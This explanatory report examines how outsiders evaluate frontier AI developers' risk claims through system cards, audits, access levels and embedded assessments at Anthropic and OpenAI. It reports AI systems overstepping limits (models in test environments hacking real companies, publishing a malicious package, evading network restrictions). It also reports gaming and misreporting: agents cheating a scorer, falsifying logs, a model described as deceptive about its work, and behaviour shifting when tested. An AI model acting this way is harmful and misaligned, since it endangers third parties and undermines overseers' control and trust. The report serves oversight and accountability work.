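cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, in either direction or size. The gap matters for Opus 5.5 as well. Anthropic announced that this model had achieved the best scores of any model on the behavioural audit, yet in more than a third of the audit transcripts, awareness of a test had influenced a choice. The record may reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or some of both. Since the rate for Opus 5 was only four percentage points lower, growing awareness is unlikely to explain a large improvement by itself.

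To measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it appears to be tested, researchers can run the same scenario in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare what the model does. They can also compare its behaviour in the audit with logs of internal use. If the model behaves well in simulations but badly in the logs, the logs are the more important result.

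OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models do not believe anyone is watching. Mallen is less pessimistic. He told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems are not gaming their tasks to serve a goal beyond the task. That would rule out the most sinister reason for behaving well in a test, but a model can adapt to an examiner without a long-term plan.

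### Deadlines and shifting thresholds

Anthropic published system cards for three new models within 60 days, on 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026. A company releasing models this quickly has an obvious reason to reuse earlier conclusions, even if no launch date forces it to. Anthropic produced no new risk report for Claude Opus 4.8 because the model did not advance capabilities beyond Claude Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the reassurance goes further than the evidence.

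Reusing an earlier verdict about capability makes sense if the new model is no stronger. Reusing a verdict about behaviour is riskier, because a weaker model can behave worse. Reuse also carries forward any mistake in the original assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, cited the company's earlier finding that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, meaning the risk from the model's own harmful behaviour, and added that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of this risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during its own tests, some of which had happened months before the July verdict.

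A company can also keep its schedule by changing what a threshold means after it has seen the result. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the next threshold for autonomous research. According to thezvi, the company went ahead based on a survey of its employees. Their experience with the model is relevant evidence, but a survey is easier to influence than a test score, and the respondents know which answer would delay their employer's product.

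The Mythos 5.1 system card describes a test of how well a helpful-only version of the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign. The model's score fell within the range associated with Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.

Both reasons are sensible. Fooling simulated people proves little about fooling real ones, and a company should not have to treat every high score on a bad test as a sign of serious danger. But the testers knew from the start that the targets were simulated. If that makes a high score inconclusive, it should also make a low score inconclusive, and the company should say so before the test. An assessor can check whether it did by comparing its explanation with the safety framework in force when testing started. It is a warning sign if the company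 gives a new reason for doubting the test only after a bad result.

### Test environments that are not sealed

Capability tests often remove the safeguards that would stop a released model from doing damage, so the test environment has to contain the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that this containment had failed and that three of the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

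The models were attempting *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the player must break into another machine and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

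In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with a matching web address. It extracted passwords and other credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's programmers to install a software package that did not exist, so it created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable,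 but it then persuaded itself that the environment was fake, partly because the systems displayed the year 2026.

In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They occurred in only six runs, or about one in 23,500, so reviewing a small sample of the transcripts would probably have missed them all. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity either.

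Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, since it had given the models false information. This fairly explains how the attacks began. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models, unlike OpenAI's, did not exploit an unknown vulnerability to get online. But the false information does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after it recognised a real system. Anthropic also says that how far Mythos 5 went to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its environment.

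The case also complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness, since Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a test and behaved worse.

Several basic checks could have prevented the attacks or limited the damage. Before running the model, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the environment. The instructions should specify which systems the model may attack, and staff should monitor the runs as they happen. Anthropic had told the models where they were but had set no limits on where they could search. It has since promised closer monitoring and more checks on its suppliers, and said it was discussing an outside review with METR that would include all the transcripts.

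Monitoring helps only if somebody can act on it quickly. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. In Anthropic's case, the malicious package reached 15 systems in less than half that time.

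### A release that OpenAI shelved

Internal tests can also stop a company from releasing a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was supposed to handle complex work in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in testing the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately describe what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted work without checking back.

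OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off, because persistence is dangerous in a model that does not stop at the limits of its authority. A capability test might score the extra persistence as an improvement, so OpenAI needed tests of the model's conduct to detect the danger.

Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help beginners seeking biological weapons.

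The Astra decision is good evidence that an internal test can stop a planned launch, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's process works reliably. The company was already under scrutiny over escaped models, and outsiders cannot know whether the same results would have stopped the release without that scrutiny. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original press report did not identify them. Without the tests, the scores and the standard the model missed, outsiders cannot tell how bad the results were or apply the same standard to the next model.

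### How Anthropic reached its verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the Astra announcement. In the executive summary of the model's system card, the company condenses hundreds of pages of results into a few conclusions.

| Risk | Anthropic's conclusion | Main evidence in the summary | What a reader cannot establish from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | CB-1 capabilities, but not CB-2 | Only modest differences from Mythos 5.1, and several of the same weaknesses | Whether better elicitation would remove the weaknesses |
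| Faster AI research | No sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI | Internal measures, comparison with staff, and outside tests | How fast the work would have gone without AI |
| Harm from the model's own behaviour | Low risk of catastrophe | The August 2026 Risk Report | What Anthropic removed from the public version of that report |
| Cyberattacks | No indication of novel offensive capabilities | Internal tests, plus tests of the safeguards | How hard the testers tried to defeat the safeguards |

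The biology verdict on Opus 5.5 depends on an earlier one on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had judged, "with some uncertainty", to fall short of CB-2. Opus 5.5 performed similarly and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying, so Anthropic gave it the same classification. The comparison is reasonable, but the corresponding paragraph for Opus 5.5 does not repeat the warning about uncertainty.

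The conclusion about AI research depends on the words "sustained" and "AI-attributable". To decide whether AI has doubled the pace of development, Anthropic has to estimate how quickly its staff would have worked without it, and separate the effect of the models from that of new employees and additional computing power. Careful analysts could reach different conclusions from the same records.

Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its determination. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release on five tasks over 10 business days, including a constrained version of a competition to speed up the training of a small language model. But METR asked whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It says it did not aim to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic could also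 review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR's result therefore broadly supports Anthropic's account but does not confirm that the company stayed below its own limit.

METR did not assess the model's alignment either. Anthropic refers readers to its August report for the verdict of low risk, but that report is public only in redacted form. Some redactions are probably necessary, since a full description of the monitoring could help a model or an attacker evade it. But readers then have to trust the company on a question where its July verdict had already needed correction.

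Anthropic's decision to release Opus 5.5 relied more on safeguards against its use in cyberattacks than on any lack of ability. The model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation that Anthropic reported. Anthropic judged the model's safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, and set them to block more than strictly necessary while it works on reducing false alarms. This is a sensible precaution, but a successful jailbreak would give an ordinary customer some of the abilities that Anthropic otherwise reserves for people it has checked.

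Anthropic publishes more than some of its competitors. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi compares system cards and calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy". But length alone doesn't let readers check a company's conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Readers can compare successive system cards, look for changed thresholds, and trace a conclusion back to the model Anthropic first based it on. They would need access to the company's own records to find a test that Anthropic ran and left out.

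## Choosing what outsiders should examine

Outside evaluators cannot check everything in a risk assessment, so someone has to choose what they examine. A practical way to choose is to list the claims behind the release decision and note who has already checked each one and how much harm could follow if it were false. Outsiders should begin with the claims that only the company has checked and that would do the most harm if wrong.

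With Claude Opus 5.5, for example, a second outside test of the model's ability to speed up AI research would have added little to METR's. Outsiders had done much less to examine Anthropic's conclusion that the model's own behaviour posed a low risk. To check that conclusion, they needed to read the unredacted August report and test the company's monitoring themselves.

There are five main forms of outside scrutiny:

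| Form | What it can verify | What it tends to miss | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | That the model has an ability, or that a safeguard fails | Internal use, company conduct, and abilities the testers did not draw out | The release depends on a claim about abilities or safeguards |
| Reviewing the company's risk report | Whether the conclusions follow from the full evidence | Anything the company does not know or does not share | The decision depends on a long argument that the public can see only in part |
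| Auditing against a standard | Whether the company keeps a particular promise or rule | Dangers that the standard leaves out | A regulator, insurer or customer has to rely on the promise |
| Embedded assessment | How live systems and staff work in practice | Areas outside the agreed scope, and what customers do later | The danger arises inside the company, for example from agents that can change its code |
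| Investigating an incident | What happened, and how | How often similar things happen unnoticed | A serious failure has occurred and the company's own account is not enough |

### Testing a model before release

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that third-party evaluators have typically tested versions of a model through an API, the kind of interface that customers' own software uses.

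If outsiders get the model to write a working exploit, or find a way past its safeguards, the company can no longer claim that this is impossible. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a failure in the company's own tests, because outsiders usually have less time and know less about how to draw out the model's full abilities. Pre-release testing is therefore most useful when outsiders bring something the company lacks, such as specialists in virology or a set of tasks that the company has never seen and so cannot have used in training.

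Pre-release testing also comes too late to prevent harm during internal use, as METR argued in January 2025. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, and pre-release testing does not cover such models.

Developers also decide whether outsiders can test a model at all. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is accompanied by a list of evaluations, and the only ones done without the developer's involvement were of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. If a system card mentions no outside test, an assessor should ask whether evaluators offered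 to run one.

### Reviewing the company's own argument

In a risk report, a company explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. An outside reviewer reads the unredacted version, questions the people who prepared it, and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This can expose a weak inference that no test of the model would reveal. For example, a company might claim that its monitors would catch sabotage after testing them only on an older, less capable model.

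When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, then answered further questions in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence, so that readers know which parts they have to take on trust.

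Revisions let the company correct mistakes, but if it quotes a favourable review, it should say which version the reviewer read. METR (2026) published two reviews of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the text as it stood on 11 February and one of a revised version it received on 3 March. METR promised an update if the public version contained further changes that affected its opinion.

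The method's weakness is that reviewers start from what the company knows. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in April 2026, and the company did not notice until July. Even an honest report written in June would have left the incidents out, and a reviewer would have had no particular reason to ask about them.

Reviewers can partly avoid this problem by building the argument themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of single models. It examined whether the AI agents working inside those companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR drew on its own tests, information from the companies and an embedded exercise. It designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release something.

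Timing limits what a review can change. On 20 October, METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 four weeks earlier, citing that report to support the decision. The review came too late to affect that decision, but it could still influence how Anthropic used the model and wrote its next report.

### Auditing practices against a standard

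Auditors can judge a company against its own policy, a law or an industry standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by an AI system, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social effects such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a model that looks safe on its own may be dangerous when a careless organisation runs it.

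A finding that a company followed its containment rules in 28 of 30 sampled tests is more useful to an insurer than a general impression that its staff are careful. But the audit can't be more demanding than the standard. Suppose a rule had required Anthropic to tell its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The company would have passed, because it told them this in the runs where they attacked real organisations. An auditor would have caught the problem only if a rule had required someone to test the connection.

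Findings also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, an auditor who approves a company's monitoring of agents that can read code but not change it should say that the approval lapses if the company lets the agents change code.

To show how much confidence an audit deserves, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

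| Level | What the auditors do | Confidence it gives | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The findings hold if that information is accurate and complete | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the company | An error or omission in the company's account is less likely to mislead the auditors | A near-term goal for companies closest to the state of the art |
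| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Higher again, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible; leading companies should help run early pilots |
| AAL-4 | Check enough to detect a company that is trying to deceive them | Rules out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible; pilots should follow those for AAL-3 |

"Frontier" here means no more than a year behind the state of the art.

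Suppose a company says it monitors every AI agent its staff use. At AAL-1, an auditor might read a description of the monitoring and look at logs the company has picked. At AAL-2, the auditor might choose the logs, interview the engineers, and look for teams whose agents run outside the monitored system. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out a hidden set of computers, and there is no established way to do that yet.

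The January 2026 paper calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice, so companies can meet its baseline by doing what the best of them had already tried. That makes the baseline realistic, but it leaves auditors dependent on the company's honesty. Several of the writers work for METR and Apollo Research, which carry out outside assessments, so they have a professional interest in outside assessment.

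An assurance level describes a particular audit. A company might earn AAL-2 for its information security without any audit of how it tests for biological risks. When a level is quoted without a scope, readers still need to know which claims it covers.

### One evaluator at Anthropic for three weeks

Some claims are hard to check from documents because they concern how a system works under pressure. For example, a developer may describe how its monitors are supposed to behave, but an outsider with only that description cannot find out whether a determined agent could get past them.

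In March 2026, Anthropic let one METR employee spend three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside the company. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing the monitoring. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

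This is strong evidence that the method works, because an outsider found several weaknesses in less than a month even though developers have their own staff looking for them. It is weaker evidence about the risk, because the evaluator at Anthropic tested only some of the monitoring and security systems, and a model might not find or try to use a vulnerability that an expert can find in three weeks.

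Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators start with three subjects:

- **Monitoring:** whether it covers the agents' important actions, and whether anyone follows up on the alerts.
- **Permissions and security controls:** which restrictions the company places on its agents, and whether the agents can get round them.
- **Alignment:** whether models show behaviour such as deception at any stage of their development and use, and whether present training methods will keep working on stronger models.

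All three concern a company's own use of AI, where outsiders usually see least. A company that worries mainly about misuse by customers may learn more from specialists who test its safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that the company should explain any refusal. They prefer continuous assessment to a visit of fixed length, because evaluators who stay can check whether a repair holds and follow up anything odd they had not planned to study. Where that is not possible, they suggest periodic visits of flexible length, with extra ones after incidents.

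They also list unannounced visits as an option. A company that knows the date of a visit can clear its backlog of alerts beforehand, so an evaluator who arrives unannounced is more likely to see how the monitoring runs on an ordinary day.

### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They appear to have been looking mainly for information that would help them fool the automated scorer judging their work.

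These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August, and took no payment from the company.

On 29 July, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

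1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally, only for testing, or with no intention of releasing them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did this change during the incident?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models work together, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

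OpenAI requested the seventh question. It was a fair question, and it produced the useful finding that impossible tasks led the agents to search widely for ways to cheat. It is also the question most likely to have an answer that lies partly outside the model.

The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's plans to prevent another. The period under investigation excluded earlier use of message boards during training and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

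These limits stopped at least one promising inquiry. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This training could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the message board, but the investigators had no mandate to find out whether it did.

#### What the investigators could not see

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. They could read what it had done but could not rerun it in the same situation with one detail changed to see whether it behaved differently. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for data and had to request it, though OpenAI provided more data on several occasions.

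OpenAI chose the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The two batches overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit. If the work had ended after the planned two days, they would have published a considerably poorer account.

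To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some broke off early. None had times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Some agents also communicated in places the main record did not cover.

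The agents under investigation had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, whereas investigators normally worry that the company might have altered the evidence. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out better forgeries.

Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

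#### OpenAI's influence on the text

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It removed some details about how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they mention.

They also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Some of those edits probably corrected real mistakes. But the edits are not marked, as redactions are, so readers cannot tell which sentences the investigators softened. A list of the substantive changes would have helped.

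OpenAI also published its own report on the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not see it beforehand and did not check its claims, so their work should not be quoted as confirming it.

Despite these limits, the investigation provides good evidence on the questions it covered. The investigators read the agents' raw reasoning, tested whether their data was complete, and described their own mistakes in detail. Their estimate of the number of agents involved is probably close. They offer no evidence on whether OpenAI has fixed the underlying problem, because the agreement didn't cover that question.

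An assessor who commissions a similar investigation should agree on the investigators' access before anything goes wrong. Investigators who already know the systems can start sooner, when the records are more likely to be complete. The agreed questions should include how the behaviour arose and whether the fixes work, even if answering them takes months longer than establishing what happened.

### Six METR evaluators at Anthropic

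On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The company says it wants to narrow the gap between outside evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

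The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Withholding the first two probably weakens the assessment only slightly. Withholding the third could matter more, because a model's architecture may affect whether anyone can follow its reasoning, and monitoring often depends on that. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since the evaluators may also work with its competitors, but says it will generally try to share those details when the stakes justify it.

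METR has to keep the team's work separate even from its own researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but means fewer colleagues can catch mistakes in the team's analysis.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

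Other partners work under different terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- **Second tier:** evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
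- **Third tier:** evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier. Only METR is at this level so far.

The phrase "independent evaluator" therefore covers very different arrangements. A favourable first-tier review deserves less weight than a favourable third-tier one, even if the reviewers are equally skilled, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable first-tier review from being published. New partners start at a lower tier so that Anthropic can see whether they keep secrets and have the necessary skills. This is sensible as long as Anthropic does not also use promotion to reward friendly reviews.

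Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The two sides negotiate these terms themselves. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, also question METR's independence because it has roots in the AI safety movement, with which Anthropic has ties.

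#### The first test of the redaction rule

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's own measurements had left this question open.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted material was hard even to describe without revealing it.

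METR writes that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" in the post, which is broader than the narrow, predefined categories in the October announcement. Anthropic should say whether the assessment ran under different terms or the categories are wider in practice than they sound.

Readers are still better off than they would be with the company's word alone, because an outside organisation has seen the evidence, stated its conclusion and warned them how much of the basis for it is missing. But they cannot examine METR's reasoning, which matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR and Anthropic's researchers were themselves significantly uncertain about what it meant, so even deep access did not settle the question.

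### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Six people who receive as much information as employees would spend most of their time trying to keep up, and some areas would go unreviewed.

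The March pilot suggests that a few outsiders can find a lot, since one METR employee found several unknown vulnerabilities in three weeks. Six people who each work 48 weeks a year have as much time as 96 such pilots, but that comparison overstates what they could find. The METR employee had a single, well-defined target, whereas the six must also read risk reports, follow training runs, investigate incidents and write up their findings. The first outsider to examine a system may also find the easiest flaws, and later ones usually take more work.

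The OpenAI investigation supports Krell's point about volume, because even for one incident, three experts had to leave most of the reading to unreliable AI agents.

Krell and the defenders of small teams are partly talking about different tasks. An evaluator can prove that a monitoring system has a serious flaw by finding just one, and a single skilled person may be enough for that. To support a claim that the company as a whole is safe, evaluators have to search every important area thoroughly. Six people can do the first task very well, but Krell is probably right about the second.

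Evaluators can estimate how much they have missed by having two people search the same system separately and comparing their lists. The method comes from ecology, where researchers use it to count animals. If the first person finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

*N = a × b ÷ c*

Suppose the first evaluator finds eight flaws and the second finds six, with three in common. The estimated total is 16. Together they have found 11, so about five remain. If only one flaw appeared on both lists, the estimate would rise to 48, and the company should conclude that most of the flaws were still undiscovered.

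The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the evaluators do not influence each other. But both evaluators tend to find the obvious flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also applies only to the system they searched. Still, readers learn more from a company that reports the overlap than from one that reports only how many flaws its evaluators found.

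A small team should therefore concentrate on the few areas where failure would be most serious, and list in its report the areas it did not reach. For Anthropic's six, monitoring of internal agents is a good place to start, because the pilot left much of it untested and other safety claims depend on it. Krell's proposed test is whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. Until it does, a report of no serious problems should be treated as evidence only about the areas the team had time to examine.

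## Deciding how much access evaluators need

A larger team cannot make up for missing access. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, for example, could not run the main model themselves. Evaluators therefore do best to ask for all the access their question requires, but no more, because each extra kind of access gives the company something else to protect.

### What each kind of access is for

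The simplest kind of access is to the model's outputs. The evaluator sends a request and reads the answer, often along with the *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. An evaluator has to run a model to find out whether it can complete a simulated attack on a network, because a description of the model isn't enough to tell.

The evaluator needs the helpful-only version of the model, with the classifiers switched off, to find out what the model could do for a user who got past the safeguards.

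Output probabilities help with answers that are too rare to turn up in a sample. A language model writes in *tokens*, short pieces of text, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer:

*P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

Here *n* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability of one token, given those before it. Suppose a harmful answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 30%. The answer will appear about once in 170,000 attempts. An evaluator who reads 10,000 samples has only about a 6% chance of seeing it, but can calculate its probability directly. The calculation covers only the exact wordings the evaluator thinks of, so it gives a lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer. It is also harder to use with models that reason at length before answering, since the probability of the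 answer depends on reasoning that varies from run to run.

A model's internal states, or *activations*, are the numbers it computes in its layers between reading a request and answering it. An evaluator needs them to tell whether the model recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic's staff look for this, but an outsider with only the transcripts cannot check their findings.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on chosen examples. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can test whether an attacker could restore an ability that safety training had suppressed. This test matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves.

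The *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. An evaluator who can read and change them can run any experiment, including those for which the company has built no interface. Evaluators need this access to judge what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

Some questions require more than running the model. An evaluator needs the training data to establish whether the model had already seen the test questions, and the internal test results to find out whether the company left out its worst results. To learn whether anyone responds to alerts overnight, an evaluator has to read the company's documents and interview its staff, which is one reason for embedded assessments.

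### Access Levels and the EU's standard

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts most of these items into three Access Levels. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time, which the paper treats as separate dimensions.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs, chain of thought, snapshots from training, a version without refusals, and control over whether the classifiers are on | Output probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks tokens, and the classifiers' responses | Full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, and direct access to the classifiers |
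| Information | The standing instructions and tools the model gets, topics included in and excluded from its training data, how the safeguards work and perform, and brief statements about internal tests | Non-public settings, and a detailed description of how the company ran its tests | A breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, and the rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
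| Possible use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Still larger jumps, when the release depends on the result |
| Matching standard in the EU Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative methods |

*Gradients* show how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would alter its output. Researchers use them to search efficiently for inputs that make a model misbehave.

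Testing a version of a model that does not refuse requests counts as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only its outputs. Seeing output probabilities from the ordinary model counts as one level higher, but the version without refusals could do more harm if misused. The levels measure how far the evaluator can see into the model, so a company cannot use them to rank security risks.

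The last row of the table is an interpretation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Its glossary defines a measure as appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art, or a more innovative method that goes beyond both.

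Charnock and colleagues treat those last three terms as a scale, with AL1 as the minimum. The scale is useful in negotiations, but the definition puts purpose first. If a risk assessment depends on how often a model does something very rare, AL1 may be neither suitable nor sufficient, even if every competitor offers the same. Charnock and colleagues accept that following best practice does not guarantee compliance. The glossary also defines best practice as the methods that AI providers themselves accept as best, so the companies that grant access have a large say in the minimum.

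The Code's rules on testing methods may require more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises them as requiring at least state-of-the-art elicitation, with fine-tuning as one example. Evaluators with AL1 access cannot fine-tune the model, so an assessment that relies on that access could fall short of the Code unless the company's own staff do the fine-tuning and share the results.

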